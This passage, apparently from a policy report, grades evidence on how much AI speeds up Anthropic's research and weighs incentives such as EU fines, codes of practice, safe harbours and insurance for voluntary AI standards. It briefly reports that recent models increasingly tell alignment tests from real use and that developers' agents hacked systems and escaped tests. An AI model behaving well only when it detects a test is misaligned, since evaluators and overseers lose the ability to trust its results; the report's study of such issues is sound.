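The grade of evidence a clause needs depends on what the evidence has to show. One Grade 4 case at one developer shows that a practice is possible, which may be enough for a recommendation but not for a requirement. The committee should write down the grade it needs before the evidence arrives, for the same reason it writes alternative wordings in advance.

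### A survey of sixteen people

During 2026, Anthropic and METR used several methods to measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. They got very different numbers, so this speedup is a good test of the scale.

In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

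METR found in May that this survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It considered two weaknesses significant:

- **Coarse answers.** The lowest probability on offer was "unlikely", defined as below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45 per cent would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1 per cent.
- **Poor calibration.** METR's earlier trials with software developers had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of staff estimating the upper limits of a model they had hardly used.

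METR rated three other problems as minor. The sample was small. The survey's title named the danger level that the answers might trigger, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Finally, Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied more risk. Anthropic said these people had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

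Only 11 of the 16 respondents chose "unlikely" before the follow-up. One of the other five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". It therefore reported 16 out of 16, when the accurate result after the follow-up was 15. A committee that receives survey results should ask for the first answers as well as the final ones.

Anthropic had also been wrong to ask whether AI could replace people completely. An AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing anyone if it did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the direction.

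METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported this, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The grader should therefore record how good a developer's evidence is separately from whether the developer's conclusion is likely to be true.

METR recommended surveying more staff, using neutral wording, and either offering an answer such as "below 1 per cent" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that would give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on research.

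### More measures by the summer

Anthropic published two larger numbers in the following months. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. In March, the median estimate among 130 staff was that the model Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought the real figure was a bit lower.

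More code doesn't mean proportionately more research, but the eightfold increase is still informative. Thomas Kwa argued in a July entry in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implied that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

Anthropic was more cautious about its work as a whole in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

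### Eleven weeks of access

From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated the question with far more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it could see:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- past data on the efficiency of algorithms and on the computing power used for training
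- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- code volume, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics

Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believed the two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their involvement probably saved weeks of misunderstanding, but it also means much of the evidence is Grade 3. METR described its pipeline of information as relatively narrow, and Anthropic denied a small number of its requests for data, as The Indian Express reported.

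The largest figure came from informal Slack polls and staff interviews. People who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Staff had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

The benchmark measure was much lower. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one.

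METR's own judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the benchmark interval, presumably because METR also allowed for things that statistics on test scores can't settle, such as whether the tests measure the right abilities. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

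The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Performance on messier work may have improved more slowly. In March, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. The ratio of 1.9 would still hold if that gap between benchmarks and useful work stayed constant, but it would be too high if the gap widened. It would also be too high if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledged this possibility.

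METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October, although other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply started expanding its training compute faster. It saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed data arrived. Someone with two weeks of access might have reported one of those earlier views as the finding.

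Inside access also changed the data, because Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October but had not released them. Thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress was no faster than before, apart from a jump with Mythos.

### Twelve times and twice

Staff productivity and the company's rate of progress are different quantities, so the figures of 12 and 2 don't contradict each other. An engineer who writes an experiment's code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the experiment to run.

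In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through the relationship in three steps. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

The first step is to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of greater computing power, since both improve models. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra's range is roughly 2.5 to 3, but she widens it to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

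Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much effective labour.

Finally, researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need a growing advantage to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary gain is about tenfold, though she says it could plausibly be substantially more or less.

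That is close to the 12 that staff reported, but it only weakly confirms their figure, because Cotra published her calculation after both numbers were public and different assumptions would have given a different answer. The model is more useful for showing what would happen if staff were wrong. Without the model's third step, a true productivity gain of 12 times would make total progress about 2.2 times as fast. If staff had overestimated threefold, and the true gain was 4 times, total progress would be 1.5 times as fast. That would still be within METR's range, but the acceleration would be considerably slower.

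The baseline also matters. METR compared Anthropic's progress with an earlier period, when staff were already using some AI. In August, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without any AI. A clause that required developers to "report how much AI speeds up research" would allow either baseline, and answers that used different ones would not be comparable.

### Most of the best evidence is missing

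METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. This work was separate from the embedded arrangement that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted text and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

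METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore can't assess the evidence for itself and, in METR's words, "has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

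McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a training technique that a rival could copy. But the redactions remove METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI, as Cotra points out. Readers can see the benchmark result, but that attribution is the most important claim and the one they are least able to check. As with sensitive biology results, a government institute could read all 100 pages and state publicly whether it would draw the same conclusions. Thezvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the company.

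It is hard to say which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might attract investors. It had also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. A grader therefore can't simply adjust the company's figures up or down to correct for self-interest.

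In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low. However, it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and said the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration overall.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how the company measures up to its safety policy. Readers should check whether that analysis uses METR's comparison period and includes the unreleased models, because a different definition might explain any difference from METR's figure.

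The table grades each measure by the best check that anyone outside Anthropic is known to have made.

| Measure | Result | What it measures | Grade | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, February report | Nobody thought the threshold met, by Anthropic's count | Whether a model could replace a junior researcher | 3 | METR saw the questions and corrected the count |
| Code volume, second quarter | 8 times | Amount of code | 2 | Overstates productivity, according to Anthropic |
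| Staff survey, March | Median of 4 times | Individual output | 2 | Self-reported |
| Anthropic's judgement, August | Less than twice | Research pace compared with having no AI | 1 | METR says the report understated acceleration |
| Slack polls and interviews, autumn | About 12 times | Individual productivity with the best internal model | 3 | Self-reported and informal |
| AECI | 1.9 times | Rate of improvement on benchmarks | 3 | Anthropic's own index, with unreleased models |
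| METR's estimate | About twice | Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks | Rests mostly on Grade 3 evidence | Most of the best evidence redacted |

Press coverage adds no further confirmation. The articles from NDTV, ETV Bharat, and Chan and Huamani share most of their sentences, so they are one news story, which repeats METR's findings. METR used both the benchmark and the polls, so its estimate is not independent of them. Independent evidence would come from a team with its own data, or one that had measured the same thing at another developer.

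### Ten developers, six volunteers

Even if an evaluator inspects records perfectly, the findings can be wrong about the industry if the sample of companies is unrepresentative. Suppose five of ten frontier developers follow a certain practice, and an evaluator invites all ten to a review. The five that follow it accept because they have nothing to hide, but only one of the other five accepts. The evaluator would then find the practice at five of the six companies reviewed, although only half of the ten follow it.

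| | Follow the practice | Do not | Share that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten developers | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| The six that took part | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| The four that declined | 0 | 4 | 0% |

The evaluator inspects the records of all six developers that agreed to take part, makes no mistakes and reports that 83 per cent follow the practice, but the true figure for all developers is 50 per cent. More careful inspection wouldn't correct the error, which comes from who agreed to take part.

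Reporting how many developers declined helps readers judge the evidence. If the evaluator writes that five of ten developers follow the practice, one doesn't and four declined, readers can tell that the true share is between 50 and 90 per cent. They can't do this if companies may withdraw silently.

Selection can make a measured effect too small as well as too large. METR (2026) had trouble with selection in its study of software developers, who had to do some of their tasks without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it believed the lower rate affected who took part. Developers who most dislike working without AI also have good reason to avoid such a study. They may be the ones who gain most from AI, in which case the measured speed-up would be too small. METR thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very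 weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Which way other evidence misleads

For a drafter, knowing the direction of an error is nearly as useful as removing it.

| Problem | Usual direction | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration: the developer prepares the case it shows | Practice looks better than it is | Can the outsider choose the case on the day? |
| Test that the model recognises as a test | The model looks safer than it is | Did the evaluator check whether the model could tell? |
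| Stale finding | Capabilities look too low; safeguards may look better or worse | What has the developer changed since? |
| Policy mistaken for practice | Compliance looks too high | Who did this last week, and where is the record? |
| Staff judging their own productivity | Gains usually look too large | Does a measure that doesn't depend on opinion agree? |
| Evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill | Criticism looks too mild | What would the evaluator lose by publishing the worst finding? |
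| Redaction | Unknown until someone independent has read the missing text | Did the redactions affect the conclusions, and in which direction? |

A test can now become a staged demonstration if the AI model recognises that it is being tested. In a November report in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 tests of a model's alignment with 36 tests of its capabilities. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Good behaviour in an alignment test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, even if an evaluator ran the test and its records are rated Grade 4.

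The age of evidence matters most for claims about capability. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, and by the end of October the company had finished training at least two more. A committee that read the report in November and treated "not yet twice as fast" as current would have relied on evidence that predated much of the acceleration METR measured.

The redactions in this case may have made METR's finding look weaker than METR thought it was, although redactions usually protect the company. Thezvi took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it published. This may be true, but readers cannot tell.

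An evaluator's dependence on a developer's goodwill is easy to record. METR lists each of its assessments as either a partnership or one with no company involvement. Of the 22 entries up to September 2026, 19 were partnerships, and the other three concerned DeepSeek and Qwen models. A mildly worded finding in one of the 19 partnership reports is less reassuring than the same finding from an evaluator that needs nothing from the company.

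A finding that goes against the likely bias deserves more weight. If the review of six volunteers had found that only two followed the practice, a committee could be fairly confident that the practice was not yet standard in the industry, because volunteers should look better than other developers. METR's May criticism of the staff survey is also more credible because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's November finding is slightly more credible because, according to thezvi, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

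## Incentives to cooperate and to adopt voluntary standards

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission on their models' hacking incidents. A few months later, according to Bloomberg, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies. At least one of the incidents was already public, so the companies might have faced proceedings even if they had said nothing. But a lawyer at another developer could conclude that volunteering bad news causes more trouble than keeping quiet.

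A developer decides separately whether to comply with a standard and whether to disclose its practices, including its failures, to outsiders. A penalty can encourage compliance while discouraging disclosure. A fine for skipping a safety test gives a company a reason to run the test, but once someone has skipped it, the same fine gives the company a reason to hide the fact. If a regulator instead promises not to penalize failures that companies report, companies will report more of them, but managers will have less reason to prevent them. A standards committee usually needs disclosure first, because it can't write good requirements to address failures it doesn't know about.

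Companies adopt some standards because doing so is profitable. Canayaz and Wang (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, estimated how the publication of AI standards affects investment by companies in general. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in machine learning standards raised capital spending by 0.22 standard deviations, while the same increase in privacy standards lowered research spending by 0.61. To isolate the causal effect, they used changes in the membership of the UN Security Council, which alter how many standards come out of committees led by its permanent members. This method works only if the changes don't affect investment in any other way, which is hard to be sure of because a Council seat also brings a country more aid. Still, the direction of the results is plausible, since a common data format saves companies work, while a privacy rule mostly protects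 other people. A standard on catastrophic risk is more like the privacy rule, so developers need some other reason to adopt it.

### How much a fine can achieve

*Article 101* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to a company that ignores an information request or answers it misleadingly. Mondaq reported this maximum correctly, but Lawfare wrongly gave it as 1 per cent.

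Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion skipped a test that its safety framework required. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion, but the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, so it might set the fine at a quarter of that, or €300 million. Suppose also that, if the company says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that the Commission finds out, and then a 50 per cent chance that it imposes a fine. The overall chance of a fine is then 5 per cent, and the expected cost of silence is €15 million (0.05 × €300 million). If the company would lose more than that by admitting it skipped the test, for instance because a large customer would leave, the threat of a fine won't persuade it to do so.

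If the company reports the failure, the Commission is certain to know about it. With the same 50 per cent chance of a fine, the expected cost of disclosure is €150 million, ten times that of silence. Disclosure is cheaper only if the fine for a self-reported failure is under €30 million, a reduction of more than 90 per cent. The table shows how both results change with the chance of detection.

| Chance that the Commission finds out | Chance of a €300 million fine | Expected cost of silence | Disclosure is cheaper if the reduced fine is below |
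|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | €3 million | €6 million |
| 10% | 5% | €15 million | €30 million |
| 40% | 20% | €60 million | €120 million |
| 80% | 40% | €120 million | €240 million |

A regulator that rarely detects failures has to waive almost the whole fine to get companies to come forward, but if it usually detects them, it can offer a modest discount and still punish the failure. Raising the cap on fines helps less than improving detection. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover, according to Lawfare, but applying that maximum here would only double the expected fine of €15 million, whereas raising the chance of detection from 10 to 40 per cent would quadruple it. Better detection requires staff, auditors and protected channels for whistleblowers. In a report cited by Lawfare, Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose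 models by 2030.

These probabilities are all invented, and no developer can know the real ones. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that several European bodies have called for strong enforcement of AI rules, while the AI Office prefers to start with dialogue. The example also leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and the Commission's power to restrict a model's sale. If a quarter of the company's turnover came from the EU, a 1 per cent chance of losing that market for six months would mean an expected loss of €50 million in revenue, more than three times the expected fine. However, the Commission would presumably restrict sales only in serious cases.

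### What signing the EU code is worth

The EU also rewards adoption of its voluntary code of practice with an easier way to show compliance. This legal recognition is weaker than the presumption of conformity given by a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out three ways for a provider of a general-purpose model to show that it meets its duties.

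| | Follows the code | Follows a listed harmonised standard | Uses its own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | May rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard is published | Authorities presume compliance, as far as the standard covers the duty | Must show that its method is adequate |
| Who has to make the case | The developer, using a method the Commission has accepted | The authority, if it thinks the developer broke the law | The developer, with no accepted method to point to |
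| Available for frontier models in 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a developer that signed the code gave its model evaluators 22 working days. In a dispute over whether that was enough, the developer can point to the code's example of 20, but the European Commission can still ask whether this model needed more. If a listed standard required 20 days, the Commission would have to prove that the developer had broken the law despite following the standard. No frontier developer can get this benefit yet because, according to the Commission, the harmonised standards now in preparation cover high-risk AI systems.

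Signing the code brings some smaller advantages. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that companies that have not signed may face more requests for information and access to their models. According to guidelines quoted in PYMNTS's *European Commission Provides Guidelines for Complying With AI Act* (2025), the AI Office may also "favourably take into account" code commitments when it sets a fine. The Act requires the Commission to take such commitments into account but does not require it to lower the fine.

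The advantage of signing the EU's code of practice comes mostly from avoiding the extra work that refusing creates. Signatories already send the AI Office reports on their models and safeguards. A company that refuses to sign has to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and then answer any further questions the Office asks.

#### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Some companies may have withdrawn, since signatories can leave at any time, but the difference does not show that four or five did. Companies also merge or change their names, and the Commission says that its list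 may be out of date.

Of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. That may be true if the claim excludes companies that sell very little in Europe.

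Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties and said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported. The Commission replies that the code imposes no obligations, and a company can ignore it without breaking the law. But the code is more specific than the Act, and the Commission suggests that companies that don't sign measure themselves against it, so Meta can't avoid the code entirely by refusing to sign.

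xAI's choice shows a weakness of letting companies sign by chapter. It has to find other ways to show that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright, but it can still call itself a signatory. According to PYMNTS, many people in the creative industries had feared that developers would opt out of the copyright chapter in particular.

#### Whether signatories were treated differently

The European Commission promised leniency until 2 August 2026 to companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. If a signatory had not yet implemented every commitment, the Commission would treat it as acting in good faith and would not reproach it for violating the AI Act. Since that date, all providers have faced the same fines.

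Any difference in enforcement after that date is harder to find. The Commission chose which companies received its August requests about training data based on what they had failed to publish or answer, regardless of whether they had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed everything and still received formal questions, so signing gives no immunity. Outsiders can't tell whether companies that refused to sign were questioned more, but the Commission could settle this by publishing the number of requests it sent to each group. In May, Lawfare argued that visibly different treatment of signatories would give other providers a concrete reason to sign.

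### Safe harbours and reduced liability

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people or companies from a penalty or a lawsuit if they meet certain conditions. It can protect an outside researcher, a company that follows a standard, or a company that reports its own failure. Depending on whom it protects, it affects the decision to do the research, follow the standard, or report the failure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting researchers and auditors who act in good faith, provided auditors follow established best practices. An evaluator who finds a way past a safeguard would then have less reason to fear legal action from the developer. They say the protection should avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for harm. This protection gives the developer no new reason to admit anything, however.

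Since 2018, companies sued in Ohio over a data breach have been able to defend themselves by showing that their security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. This gives managers a reason to adopt a voluntary framework. But if the framework is weak, a company could follow it fully and victims could still be left without compensation. California's SB 813 is more cautious because it treats an audit only as evidence.

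The EU has a partial equivalent for developers that cooperate after a problem arises. If the Commission identifies a serious systemic risk, the developer can offer commitments to address it. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it will take no further action, a procedure that Lawfare compares with settlements in EU competition law. Because the Commission has to identify the risk first, this rewards cooperation more than coming forward voluntarily. The commitments could also be vague.

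A legislator could encourage developers to disclose failures earlier by reducing, but not removing, the penalties for failures they report themselves. For example, a developer that reported a skipped test within ten days would get a much smaller fine, as long as it had not skipped the test deliberately, nobody had come to serious harm, and it ran the test before continuing. The authority could still impose the full fine if it had found out independently before the report arrived. A standards body can't reduce penalties, but it can write the reporting form and ask the legislator for access to the anonymised reports.

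### Public contracts, insurance and ratings

Governments can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't meet a standard. Under the US programme FedRAMP, for example, cloud companies that want to sell to federal agencies generally have to pass a security assessment based on NIST's controls. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar approach for frontier AI, with stronger audit requirements in areas such as health and defence. Governments could also require disclosure, for instance by asking for a redacted copy of the latest audit with each bid.

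Public contracts matter less to a developer that earns most of its revenue elsewhere, and a ministry that urgently wants the most capable model may waive its own conditions. Officials can also use purchasing power for purposes that have little to do with a standard, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. Companies will trust a procurement rule more if it names the required documents and lets rejected bidders appeal.

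Insurance gives companies a reason to disclose information privately. An insurer may refuse to pay a claim if the company hid an important fact, so a company seeking cover has to weigh that risk against the higher premium that disclosure could bring. Insurers also have their own reasons to support standards. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty electrical equipment was costing them money. Those insurers had many fires to learn from, whereas an insurer of frontier AI has hardly any losses on which to base a premium. No insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, and the largest developers can meet small claims from their own funds, so they have less need for insurance.

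Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover for those risks. Two of the paper's contributors could benefit from this advice because they work for the AI Underwriting Company. Insurers would keep developers' answers to their questions confidential, so a standards committee would benefit only if insurers published which practices lower premiums.

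Ratings influence companies by embarrassing them. If large companies mainly want to avoid a very low rank, as the transparency index's researchers suggested, ratings encourage the worst companies to improve but have little effect on those in the middle. Ratings also treat disclosures unequally. A company can usually improve its score by publishing the size of its safety team, but its score may fall if it admits that the team missed a dangerous result. A rating organisation could reduce this problem by giving separate marks for the failure, for reporting it promptly and for fixing it. The company would still lose points for the failure, but fewer than if someone else had revealed it.

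### The threat of a binding rule

Companies may also adopt a voluntary standard to avoid something stricter. If the EU code had not been ready by August 2025, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Act would have allowed the Commission to write common rules itself. Developers that disliked the code therefore had to weigh it against Commission rules they might have disliked more.

In the EU, binding duties apply whether or not a company signs the code on general-purpose models or the separate code on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code when the rules behind it began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Many more organisations signed it than signed the code on general-purpose models, but many more organisations generate content than develop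 such models, so the difference is weak evidence of which incentive is stronger.

In the United States, no known rule takes effect if a company declines to submit a model for testing, though officials can pressure developers in other ways.

The threat of regulation can also discourage disclosure. If legislators are deciding whether voluntary measures are enough, every failure a company admits is an argument for regulating it. Companies therefore have the most reason to look reliable when a standards body most needs to know what goes wrong. Legislators could weaken this effect by setting a date for the binding rule and leaving its details open. Companies would then have a reason to supply accurate evidence, because the rule would come anyway and might be unworkable without it.

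### What nuclear operators had

In 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other operators inspect each plant and give it a confidential rating. At a closed meeting with their peers, chief executives learn how their plants compare. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute's first decade and argued that this peer pressure had substantially improved safety. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the period, but the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO does not account for the whole improvement.

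The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting it to change enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president wrote to the owner's board only after the shutdown, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

| Condition | Nuclear operators in the 1980s | Frontier developers in 2026 |
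|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Another serious accident could have closed plants across the country | An accident might bring rules for all, but could also send customers to a rival |
| Competition | Most operators were local monopolies with regulated prices | Developers compete for customers, staff and investors |
| Regulator | Could shut any plant | The EU can restrict a model in its own market; American testing is voluntary |
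| Comparable facts | Plants could count the same events, such as unplanned shutdowns | Few agreed measures, and systems change within months |
| Insurance | The industry's insurer took INPO's ratings into account in its premiums | As of January 2026, insurers were still seeking decisions on which AI risks they could exclude |

Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to sharing information about failures. A nuclear plant operator in Pennsylvania lost no customers by telling one in California how a valve had failed, but a developer that explains how its agents escaped a test may also reveal how it trains them. INPO also keeps its ratings secret from the public. If frontier developers copied this arrangement without a strong regulator behind it, they could disclose their failures only to each other and present this as oversight.

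A standards body could still take its findings to the top of the company, as INPO does. Reviewers could present them to the chief executive and the board, and ask for a dated reply to each serious finding. This would work even if rivals never saw one another's results.

### Objections to voluntary standards

#### The largest companies write them

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who support standards for advanced AI, list industry capture among the drawbacks because companies' staff are heavily represented in standards organisations. Legal rewards make this worse, because if following a standard can defeat a lawsuit, companies gain financially from every weak clause in it. They can also gain from strict clauses. A developer that already gives evaluators 20 days may welcome a requirement to do so, because it would raise its competitors' costs but not its own.

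Companies can take part without controlling the text, for example when independent experts lead the drafting, as they did for the EU code. Meta's refusal to sign the code suggests that at least one large company didn't get what it wanted, but it doesn't show what the others obtained. A better safeguard is to tie the legal benefit of following a text to how much independent checking the text has had. Following a text that companies largely wrote themselves might count as evidence in court, but the burden of proof would shift only if a public authority had examined the text clause by clause.

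A commenter who had written an earlier report on the subject raised a different problem in response to the post by O'Keefe and colleagues, which is that standards usually spread good practice from the leaders to everyone else and rarely change what the leaders do. This is a fair description of most industries, but frontier developers don't all lead in the same things. One may give evaluators generous access but monitor its own agents badly, while another does the opposite. A standard can spread each company's better practice to the other.

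#### Companies tick boxes

Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Incentives add to this risk, because a company that wants a contract or a lower fine needs only the certificate. O'Keefe and colleagues propose standards that forbid a company to infer that a system is safe merely because it has met every item on a list. This is sensible, but auditors can't observe what a company infers. They can more easily ask for the last release that a risk assessment delayed or changed. If no assessment has changed anything in 40 releases, the company may be unusually careful from the start, or its staff may be filling in the forms after the release decision. The dates on the forms would help auditors tell which. Auditors should also choose some of their own tests, so that a company can't prepare only for the items on the list.

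#### Companies drop their pledges

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this change is that less careful companies may overtake a careful one that pauses alone. But the new promise does not apply when a competitor is close, which is when the pressure to compromise on safety is greatest.

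The same policy weakened Anthropic's commitment to act but strengthened its commitment to disclose, by making regular risk reports a central part of its approach. METR was able to publicly criticise part of the first report within months. The change helped people gathering evidence but was a loss for those who had relied on Anthropic to stop. A single grade for "commitment to safety" would hide this difference.

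Laws that hold companies to their own promises don't fully prevent companies from weakening those promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them rewrite them. If a company can be punished for breaking a promise but not for weakening it, a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less. The EU code guards against this somewhat better, because a company that withdraws its signature still has duties under the AI Act and must show how it meets them by other means.

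A voluntary standard can make withdrawal slower and more visible by requiring, for example, 90 days' notice, a published reason, and continued compliance for any model already in training when the company gives notice. The notice period would give customers, regulators and staff time to object before the practice changed. For costly commitments such as a pause, the standard could let a company sign on condition that the duty begins only when named competitors have signed too. This would address the complaint that the first company to commit falls behind, although lawyers would have to check the terms against competition law. A government could avoid the competition law problem by making the commitment a legal duty for all the companies.
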